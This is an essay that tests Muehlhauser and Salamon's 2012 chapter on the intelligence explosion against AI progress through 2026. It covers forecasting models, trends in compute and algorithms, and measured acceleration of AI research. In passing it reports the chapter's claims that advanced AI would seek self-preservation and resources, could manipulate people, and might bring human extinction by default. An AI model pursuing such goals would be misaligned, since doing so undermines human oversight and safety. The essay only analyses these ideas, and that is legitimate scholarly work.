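# Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) against later AI progress

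## What the chapter claimed and which claims can be checked

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" for Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against a technological singularity, an event or period in which machines or enhanced humans would radically change civilisation. They ask how likely people are to build human-level artificial intelligence before 2100, whether far more capable machines would soon follow, and what would then happen to the things people value. They use "intelligence explosion", a phrase I. J. Good introduced in 1965, to mean a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of humanity.

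Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute took its present name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had just acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the two organisations wanted to avoid brand confusion. The printed chapter has the new name in the affiliation line but an email address at the old domain. Its copyright year is 2012, though Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* lists April 2013 as the month of publication.

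### Versions of the text

The chapter's claims grew milder over several versions. In January 2011 Salamon and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, submitted an extended abstract for the volume. *The Intelligence Explosion*, which had the same subtitle as the chapter, said the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff looked "comparatively small, although non-negligible". By December 2011 Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as co-author and was posting drafts online for comment under the name lukeprog. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog 2011) still listed Salamon first and said AI was "likely to lead rather quickly to machine superintelligence". The published chapter lists Muehlhauser first and replaces "likely" with "a good chance".

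MIRI also offers a free version of the chapter that differs in places from the printed one. It omits about two pages on two theoretical results: AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal agent, which no computer can run exactly, and the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite helps. In the printed chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon cite both as breakthroughs that make it unreasonable to be confident that AI will not come this century.

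### What counts as intelligence, and as AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon start from a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew out of definitions across the cognitive sciences: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They call this optimization power. Then they imagine two agents that can reshape the world to their liking equally well, one of which needs much more computing time to do it. The thriftier agent seems the more intelligent, so they follow Yudkowsky and divide by cost:

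intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

The ratio doesn't refer to human minds, and Muehlhauser and Salamon chose it partly to avoid objections to human-centred notions of intelligence. By this measure, however, a machine that gets more computers gains optimization power but no intelligence, even though the chapter lists extra computing resources among the advantages that could make AIs "vastly more intelligent" than people. Readers of a 2012 draft complained about this, and Muehlhauser and Salamon conceded the point in a footnote to the printed chapter.

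Muehlhauser and Salamon follow Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in defining "AI" as systems that match or exceed the intelligence of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". They inserted the word "intelligence" in editorial brackets, where lukeprog's draft had "cognitive performance". Read literally, the change raises the bar, because intelligence in their sense takes account of the resources used. A program that equalled a good chemist while using a thousand times the resources would not have matched the chemist's intelligence. They probably did not intend this, since the consequences they describe depend on what the machines can do. It is fairer to hold them to the looser reading, which is human-level performance across the board.

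Muehlhauser and Salamon's example of a system that falls short is Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They write that it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science, even with a month's warning to prepare. A real AI, in their sense, could invent new technologies, acquire social skills and use them to manipulate people, and learn its way around unfamiliar social and physical surroundings. The physical part matters for any later check, because a system that did brilliant science but could not cope with an unfamiliar building would meet only part of this description. The phrase "virtually all" does not specify how much failure is allowed.

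The definition doesn't specify a method, so it covers both whole brain emulation and de novo AI. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain's structure on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its thinking, reusing what evolution has already produced. De novo AI is AI whose intelligence is newly designed or trained.

### The three claims and what they leave out

The chapter defends three claims:

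1. There is "a substantial chance" that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion "could destroy everything we value", while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

The claim about an explosion is conditional, so a century without human-level AI would leave it untested. It also doesn't specify how quickly the explosion would happen. Muehlhauser and Salamon note that others disagree about how fast and how local a takeoff would be, and they decline to enter that debate. Hardly any outcome would contradict "could destroy", because even if an uncontrolled explosion went well, it would still be true that it could have gone badly. Later in the chapter, they write much more firmly that the goals they expect advanced AIs to share suggest that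 "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction". That claim is better to test because it could more easily turn out to be wrong.

Muehlhauser and Salamon do not tell a detailed story of the future, because a story with many probable steps can still be improbable as a whole. Nor do they assume that Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) will continue, that progress in hardware determines progress in software, that technological trends are exponential, or that AI progress will speed up. Other contributors to the same volume attacked these assumptions. Theodore Modis argued that technologies follow S-curves and level off, and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued that the pace of change is already falling. Salamon and Bostrom had made a similar disclaimer about Moore's law in the 2011 abstract. The chapter also does not assume that machines will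 be conscious, since a chess program pursues its goal without any inner life and a machine could reshape the world in the same way.

Muehlhauser and Salamon instead offer the idea of a convergent outcome, one that can come about along many different paths, as eyes did in evolution and markets did in human societies. They cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to argue that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it makes the conclusion harder to test. If Moore's law had ended in 2013, the chapter would have lost one of the factors that might hasten AI but none of its premises. The argument also depends on an intelligence explosion being a convergent outcome, which at this point in the chapter they say they believe but don't argue for.

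### Between 10% and 90%

Muehlhauser and Salamon put numbers on a forecast of their own only once. After surveying what might speed or slow progress, they call it "misguided" to be 90% confident that AI will succeed "in the coming century", and add that 90% confidence that it "will not arrive before the end of the century also seems wrong". They caution against too much confidence by citing failed predictions, including Herbert Simon's in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Their reasons for not being too doubtful are the breakthroughs already made, the factors that could speed progress, and the apparent feasibility of brain emulation. They say that their claim is "not scientific", because technological forecasting is not advanced enough, but that they believe it is reasonable.

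The two windows do not quite match. "The coming century" runs from 2012 to about 2112, and "the end of the century" is 2100. The mismatch turns out to be harmless. AI that arrives by 2100 has also arrived by 2112, so the probability for the shorter window can never be the larger of the two:

0.1 < P(AI by 2100) ≤ P(AI by 2112) < 0.9

An earlier draft had "decade" where the printed text has "century", which may be how the mismatch arose. The edit changed the claim considerably. In the draft, the authors warned only against being 90% sure of AI within ten years, so someone who was 95% sure of AI by 2100 could have agreed with them.

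A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AI arrives by 2100, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.01. If AI does not arrive by then, the 10% and 90% forecasts swap scores and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25. The chapter's own forecast has no score because it rules out only the extremes, and the range it leaves open includes probabilities that would score almost perfectly and others that would score terribly, whatever the outcome. If AI does arrive by 2100, the best scores will belong to people who gave probabilities of 90% or above, whom the chapter called misguided.

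One reader of the 2012 draft thought that "a significant probability" could surely be improved on and asked for a probability density function, a curve that spreads the forecast over the years. With a curve, readers could check in any given year how much probability Muehlhauser and Salamon had put on AI having arrived by then, instead of waiting until 2100. The printed chapter does not include one. A footnote describes a toy model in which a weighted coin flip each year determines whether AI arrives, but Muehlhauser and Salamon offer it only as a starting point. The opening sentence, that humans may create human-level AI this century, survived almost unchanged, though a commenter on Muehlhauser's draft had objected that it "says so little". Another reader, new to the subject, could not see how the conclusion followed from the pages before it.

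The wide range can be defended because the chapter was meant to inform a decision about funding AI safety research. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that uncertainty is not a "get out of prediction free" card, because anyone who decides against funding that research has already bet that AI is not near. Their argument depends almost entirely on the lower bound. If the chance of AI this century is above 10% and the stakes are what they say, the research is worth funding, and whether the true figure is 30% or 70% makes little difference to the decision. The true figure still matters a great deal for judging whether they were good forecasters.

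### Muehlhauser on judging old forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser asked how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been. Muehlhauser was working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at the time, a grantmaker that needed such forecasts for its own decisions. The main finding was that past forecasts provide very little evidence on the question, for seven reasons, most of which apply to the 2012 chapter.

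The first obstacle to checking a forecast is imprecise wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder, because it is unclear whether a program that plays excellent chess and does nothing else would qualify. The chapter's phrases "virtually all domains of interest" and "fairly rapidly" are vague in the same way. Muehlhauser accepts that a vague forecast can still be checked if it comes out true, or false, on every reasonable reading. Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check for lack of data. This is a particular problem for the chapter, because a strict check of its definition would require comparing people and machines in every domain, along with the resources each used.

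Forecasters also tend not to say how confident they are, or they use words such as "likely" that different people take to mean very different probabilities. The chapter does better on this than most of the forecasts in Muehlhauser's survey because it gives the two bounds, but it also uses "substantial" and "good", which are similarly open to interpretation.

Correct predictions are less impressive if they were easy to make, so Muehlhauser wants a baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people from the time. The chapter provides a rough baseline by reporting that many experts already expected AI by 2050 or 2100. By that standard, predicting "a substantial chance before 2100" was hardly daring. Fewer people believed there was a chance of a catastrophe, so a successful prediction there would count for more.

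Muehlhauser's remaining points concern what anyone could learn from a forecast that came true. Few of the old forecasters had a reason to try hard for accuracy, since nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser and Salamon didn't set a date for a review either, and they worked for an institute whose mission had taken the arrival of smarter-than-human machines seriously from the start. A single success also can't show which method worked. The chapter goes through expert opinion, hardware trends, the years since AI research began, evolution and several other guides, then ends with an overall judgement that doesn't follow from any one of them. The last of the seven reasons is that past exercises may not resemble the forecasts people want to make now. The best evidence Muehlhauser could find came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose longest questions ran for 25 years, compared with 88 years for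 the chapter's forecast.

Sorted by these standards, its main claims fall out as follows.

| Claim in the chapter | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware will be far more powerful, and data sets much larger, within a few decades | Checkable now | Both are quantities, and fourteen years have passed |
| Demand for machine workers will grow as narrow AI nears human ability | Checkable now | Spending and adoption leave records |
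| Brain emulation will develop more predictably than de novo AI | Checkable now, in part | Forecasts for both routes exist from before 2012 |
| Almost any advanced AI will try to preserve itself and gain resources | Checkable now, in part | Researchers can test present systems, but the claim concerns more advanced ones |
| Human-level AI will exist before 2100 | A yes could come in any year, a no only in 2100 | The deadline is far off |
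| Vastly superhuman AI will follow human-level AI | Checkable only later | Human-level AI has to exist first |
| Human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI | Checkable only later | If it came true, nobody would be left to check |
| The chance of AI is "substantial", the chance of an explosion "good" | Too vague to check | Neither word has a number |
| The explosion will come "fairly rapidly" | Too vague to check | Months and decades both fit |
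| An uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything people value | Too vague to check | A good outcome would not contradict it |

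## When human-level AI would arrive, and what would speed or slow it

Muehlhauser and Salamon consider six ways of predicting when human-level AI will arrive: expert opinion, hardware trends, the years since AI research began, the share of human abilities that machines can match, the fact that evolution produced intelligence, and the amount of research effort the problem is likely to attract. They have limited confidence in all six, and give a calculation only for the one based on the years since AI research began, in a footnote.

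### The coin-toss model

AI research is usually dated from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon imagine a weighted coin tossed every year since then, with AI arriving the first time it comes up "AI". Nobody knows the weighting. If the chance of "AI" were 90% each year, the chance of 56 years without it would be 0.1^56, practically zero. At 10% it would be 0.9^56, about 0.3%. At 1% it would be 57%, so a long wait would be no surprise. The wait so far is strong evidence against any weighting that makes AI likely next year, but it does little to show whether the coin would take 200 years on average or two million.

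To get a forecast from this, one has to decide how plausible each weighting was before the first toss, which Muehlhauser and Salamon do not do. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every weighting p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n years without AI is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p gives the chance of m more years without AI, after n years without it:

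∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

The chance that AI arrives within those m years is therefore m ÷ (n + m + 1). For someone in 2012, when n = 56, the chance is 14/71, or 20%, by 2026 and 88/145, or 61%, by 2100. For someone in 2026, when 70 years have passed and n = 70, the chance by 2100 is 74/145, or 51%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed this kind of model for Open Philanthropy and found a serious fault in the uniform prior. That prior implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based partly on how long other fields had taken to reach their major goals. This changes the formula to m ÷ (n + m + 299), which lowers the forecasts considerably.

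| Forecast made in | AI by | Uniform prior | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2026 | 20% | 4% |
| 2012 | 2100 | 61% | 20% |
| 2026 | 2100 | 51% | 17% |

The choice of prior matters more than the fourteen extra years do. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that the interval between tosses makes little difference, and they were right for their purpose, since monthly tosses with a uniform prior also give 61% by 2100. Only the early years are sensitive to the interval. Davidson found that the chance of AI in the first decade rises from 83% with a toss every two years to 99% with a toss every month.

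A bigger weakness is that the model's estimate for 2100 fell between 2012 and 2026, while AI was advancing faster than ever. The model's only input is whether human-level AI has arrived, so a year in which nothing worked and a year in which machines proved famous theorems both count as another year without it. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close human-level AI is, and acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence.

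### What the authors said later

In an online discussion in 2013, Muehlhauser gave a median estimate of about 2065, assuming no general halt to science. This is close to the coin-toss model, which reaches 50% in 2069 with a uniform prior. He said that no published AI progress had changed his estimate, but that the 2008 financial crisis had made it slightly later. Elites had almost entirely failed to deal with the causes of the crisis, which suggested to him that economic growth would be slower. He remembered Yudkowsky's median as around 2035.

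Muehlhauser's 2016 report for Open Philanthropy is more precise. It forecasts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical worker. Muehlhauser suggested a stricter test, in which the machine should match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The report's 70% interval for HLMI was 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2026 to 2136. Muehlhauser called the interval unstable, and wrote in a footnote to the version on Coefficient Giving's website that the answer on another day might well be 15 to 90 years.

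Muehlhauser also "confidently" predicted that no HLMI would arrive within ten years. That deadline passed in 2026, and he was correct, because no AI system can do 95% of occupations, many of which are manual. He admitted that this kind of lower bound rests on little more than gut feeling, so the correct prediction is weak evidence for his method.

Salamon has said less about dates. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Salamon wrote of being "pretty ignorant" about them, and of not being too surprised if the period of highest risk was a couple of years away or more than thirty.

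Experts at the time mostly expected human-level AI earlier than Muehlhauser did. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists surveys from 2009 to 2013 with median dates between 2035 and 2050. Most of the participants worked on human-level AI or were enthusiastic about it. Muehlhauser thought the best survey was the one sent to the hundred most cited living AI scientists, but only 29 replied. Their median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. HLMI did not arrive by 2024, which was the likely outcome if the chance was 10%.

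### Money, chips and algorithms

Muehlhauser and Salamon list seven things that could speed progress toward human-level AI: more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, accelerated science, economic incentives, and the advantage of being first. They also list four that could slow it: an end to Moore's law, easier discoveries running out, societal collapse, and people deciding not to build AI.

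Muehlhauser and Salamon were right about hardware, and they probably underestimated it. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Six years of growth at that rate would multiply training compute by more than 15,000, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would multiply it by eight.

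Much of the difference came from higher spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Companies could buy more chips even if chips stopped improving, so an end to Moore's law would have been a smaller obstacle than it looked in 2012.

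The largest training runs can't keep growing five times a year indefinitely, because the world's total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At those rates, the largest runs would eventually use all of it. Growth in chip sales has also slowed. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

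The economic incentive to improve AI arrived early. In May 2013 Muehlhauser named "a tipping point in development incentives" as something that could upset forecasts, and by 2016 he thought it might already be under way. He cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had argued that once an AI product is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums and attract more research. Russell thought that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

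Muehlhauser and Salamon also expected political and private actors to race each other once AI seemed within reach. Since 2022, 72% of the computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This concentration fits a race, but ordinary commercial demand would also explain much of it.

For better algorithms, their example was chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003 Deep Junior played at a similar level with 0.015 trillion. That is a 100-fold gain in six years, or 100^(1/6) ≈ 2.15-fold a year. Language models have improved faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates:

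- Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold.

Compounded over six years, these rates give a gain of between 500-fold and 4,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the chess figure covers the computing a program uses while playing, whereas Epoch AI's covers training. Some of the gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explained that many new methods help very little in small runs and a great deal in large ones, so the effects of better algorithms and more hardware on the pace of progress are not fully separate.

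The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

It is harder to judge whether the easy advances are running out. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That steady rise has taken a fivefold increase in training compute each year. We would expect this if each advance were harder than the last and companies were paying to keep up the pace. But a point on the index is not a fixed amount of ability, so progress may be speeding up or slowing down even though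 the score rises steadily.

Datasets have grown about as Muehlhauser and Salamon expected, or faster. They cited a rule of thumb that the density of disk storage doubles every 18 months. The datasets for training language models double every eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), which cites Stanford's AI Index.

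Muehlhauser and Salamon expected science in general to speed up through growing universities in China and India, drugs that improve concentration, and online collaboration. AI has since become a research tool too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, though this figure doesn't show how much faster the biologists work.

Society has not collapsed, and the pandemic that began in 2020 did not interrupt the growth in computing. Disinclination has so far been mostly talk and does not yet show up in the figures for training compute. In 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* responded by proposing to set thresholds first and slow development only if a company crosses one.

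### Brain emulation and the route they missed

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought the arrival of whole brain emulation would be easier to predict than that of de novo AI. Emulation seemed to require mostly engineering advances, such as better microscopes, automated scanning and larger computers, whereas nobody knew what ideas de novo AI still needed.

Forecasts for emulation have been poor. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said that a detailed artificial human brain could be built within ten years, but nobody has come close. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. An emulation would also need to reproduce how each neuron behaves, not just the wiring.

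Even the hardware is hard to forecast. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2016 that estimates of how much computing the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. AI Impacts had used assumptions from a brain emulation workshop to estimate when a machine could compete on cost with a person earning $100 an hour, and got dates from 2027 to 2055.

By 2013 Muehlhauser expected de novo AI to come first, which now looks very likely. That alone wouldn't refute the chapter, since a slower route can still be more predictable. But de novo AI has also followed some regular trends, which is stronger evidence against the chapter. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing used to train it, had more than a decade of evidence behind them.

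Muehlhauser and Salamon asked whether anyone could find a measure of AI progress that is regular enough to extrapolate and that reaches a known level when human-level AI arrives. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this measure. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put its doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A year of growth is almost fourfold at the slower rate and about 6.5-fold at the faster one, so extrapolations over several years soon diverge. No one knows, either, what task length would amount to human-level AI.

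The chapter's largest omission is the method that produced these trends. It mentions neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, only in passing as an idea borrowed from neuroscience, and it does not mention general models trained on vast amounts of text. Muehlhauser and Salamon saw that large datasets had done more for speech recognition and translation than clever programming had, but those programs each did one task. They did not suggest that a single program could learn to translate, write code and prove theorems from the same training. Brain science also did not drive the change in the way they expected. In 2016 Muehlhauser noted that people often credited recent progress to learning algorithms that happened to suit graphics chips, and he still listed the discovery of the brain's own algorithms as a possible future development.

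### How close AI is in late 2026

Watson, which "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" gives as an example of a system that fell short of human-level AI, could not have done original science with a month's notice, but current systems can. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

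Forecasters with strong tournament records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by MIRI's leaders. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Ordinary paid work has been harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model still fails on most of the projects, and the index includes only work that a person can do at a computer.

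Models also still make mistakes that people find surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

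"Virtually all domains of interest" is therefore still too strong a description. The chapter's definition includes coping with unfamiliar physical surroundings, which neither the proofs nor the freelance projects test. Muehlhauser foresaw this uneven pattern in 2016, when he wrote that a machine would probably be vastly superhuman at many jobs by the time it reached human level at the last one. By that reasoning, when AI will meet the chapter's definition depends on its weakest abilities, so progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the date.

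Forecasters still disagree about how long the rest will take. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is higher than the chapter's, which requires only human-level performance. The range covers the different authors' views, but all of them thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

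Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* had earlier cited him as an example of someone with long timelines, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two targets may differ, so the five-year gap is only rough evidence that he changed his mind. Erdil's date is still 25 years earlier than the one Muehlhauser gave in 2013.

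## Whether AI that builds AI would bring an intelligence explosion

If human-level AI arrives, Muehlhauser and Salamon see "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They start from the modest premise that humans are probably nowhere near the highest possible intelligence and are simply the first intelligence of their kind to evolve. Computers had already passed people at arithmetic, chess and memory, and the two thought similar gains were possible in general reasoning and in designing technology. The AI proofs of 2026 bear this out for mathematics, since no person had managed them. But the premise only establishes that intelligence above the human level is possible, and an explosion also requires machines to reach it quickly.

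### Seven advantages of software

Muehlhauser and Salamon list seven advantages that a software mind would have over a brain. Today's models have most of them, at least in part.

| Advantage | Reason given in the chapter | Today's models |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware | A brain has at most about 100 billion neurons, but a machine could fill a warehouse | Yes: they train and run in large data centres |
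| Speed | Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, and software can move to faster chips | Yes: they read and write much faster than people |
| Serial depth | Neurons are too slow for the brain to do more than about 100 steps in a row quickly | Yes: reasoning models can work through thousands of steps |
| Copying | A second AI needs only more hardware, and it has all the skills of the first | Yes |
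| Editing | Developers can change software precisely and repeat the change | Partly: they can retrain a model but can't rewrite its skills line by line |
| Shared goals | Copies that want the same thing avoid many of the conflicts in human organisations | Unclear: copies start out identical but can receive conflicting instructions |
| Rationality | A machine could follow the best plan however tedious it was | Partly: they are tireless but inconsistent |

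The ability to copy AIs probably matters most for an intelligence explosion. When a person takes a course, only that person improves, but copies of an AI that becomes 10% better at earning money can replace every other AI on the same hardware. Copies can also divide up a job. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

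The chapter has dated most in what it says about editing and rationality. Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined that an AI might be a transparent program whose source code someone could improve directly, and they thought designers could build it to reason by the rules of probability. Today's models learn from human writing, and nobody can read most of what they have learned. They are also still inconsistent, as their mistakes on easy questions show.

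### The feedback loop and who drives it

The argument for an explosion starts with people building an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. That AI then designs a better one, which is also better at design, so the next improvement comes sooner or goes further. In the chapter's words, a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Muehlhauser and Salamon add that "self-improvement" is a slightly misleading name, because an AI could also build a separate successor, or several AIs could design the next generation together. They leave the detailed case to the philosopher David Chalmers.

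Muehlhauser and Salamon expected almost any advanced AI to try to improve itself, because being more intelligent would usually help it achieve its goals, whatever they were. They counted self-improvement among the "convergent instrumental goals", which are useful for almost any final goal.

The loop that exists in 2026 doesn't depend on that, because developers choose to use AI for AI research and have commercial reasons to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's share prospectus as making "closing the loop" its core business plan and warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed. An AI with no wish to improve itself could therefore take part in an intelligence explosion, which makes this part of the argument stronger than it was in 2012. Because developers make the decision, people can also still interrupt the loop. On 30 November Amodei proposed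 a legal cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a breakthrough model to develop the next one, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026).

### The last few percent of the work

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon consider a bottleneck. While AI can do only part of the work of designing AI, the part left to people holds everything up. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time it used to take people, and does that share s times as fast. The total speed-up is then

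1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of design work done by AI | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 51% | 2.04 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 98% | 50 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

If AI works almost instantly, raising its share of the work from 50% to 51% hardly matters, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the speed of the whole process. An explosion could then follow years of unimpressive speed-ups, so those years would not be evidence against one. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, the last few percentage points make little difference, and the overall speed-up can never exceed tenfold. The suddenness of an explosion therefore depends on both how much of the work AI does and how fast it does it.

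The formula also assumes that researchers need every kind of work in fixed proportions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, examined this assumption using figures from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would free only that half for other work. With fixed proportions, total output and the amount of code could then at most double, so the assumption can't account for an eightfold increase.

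Kwa concluded that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by running an extra experiment instead of thinking longer about which one to run. On a standard economic model that allows for this, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered the estimate to about 2.5 because some of the extra code may be padding or do things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. If these problems are worse than Kwa thought, the simple bottleneck formula may be closer to the truth.

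### What the companies have measured

The most detailed measurement of the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

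The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

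METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. Outsiders can see reasonable evidence that progress has sped up, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement about the cause.

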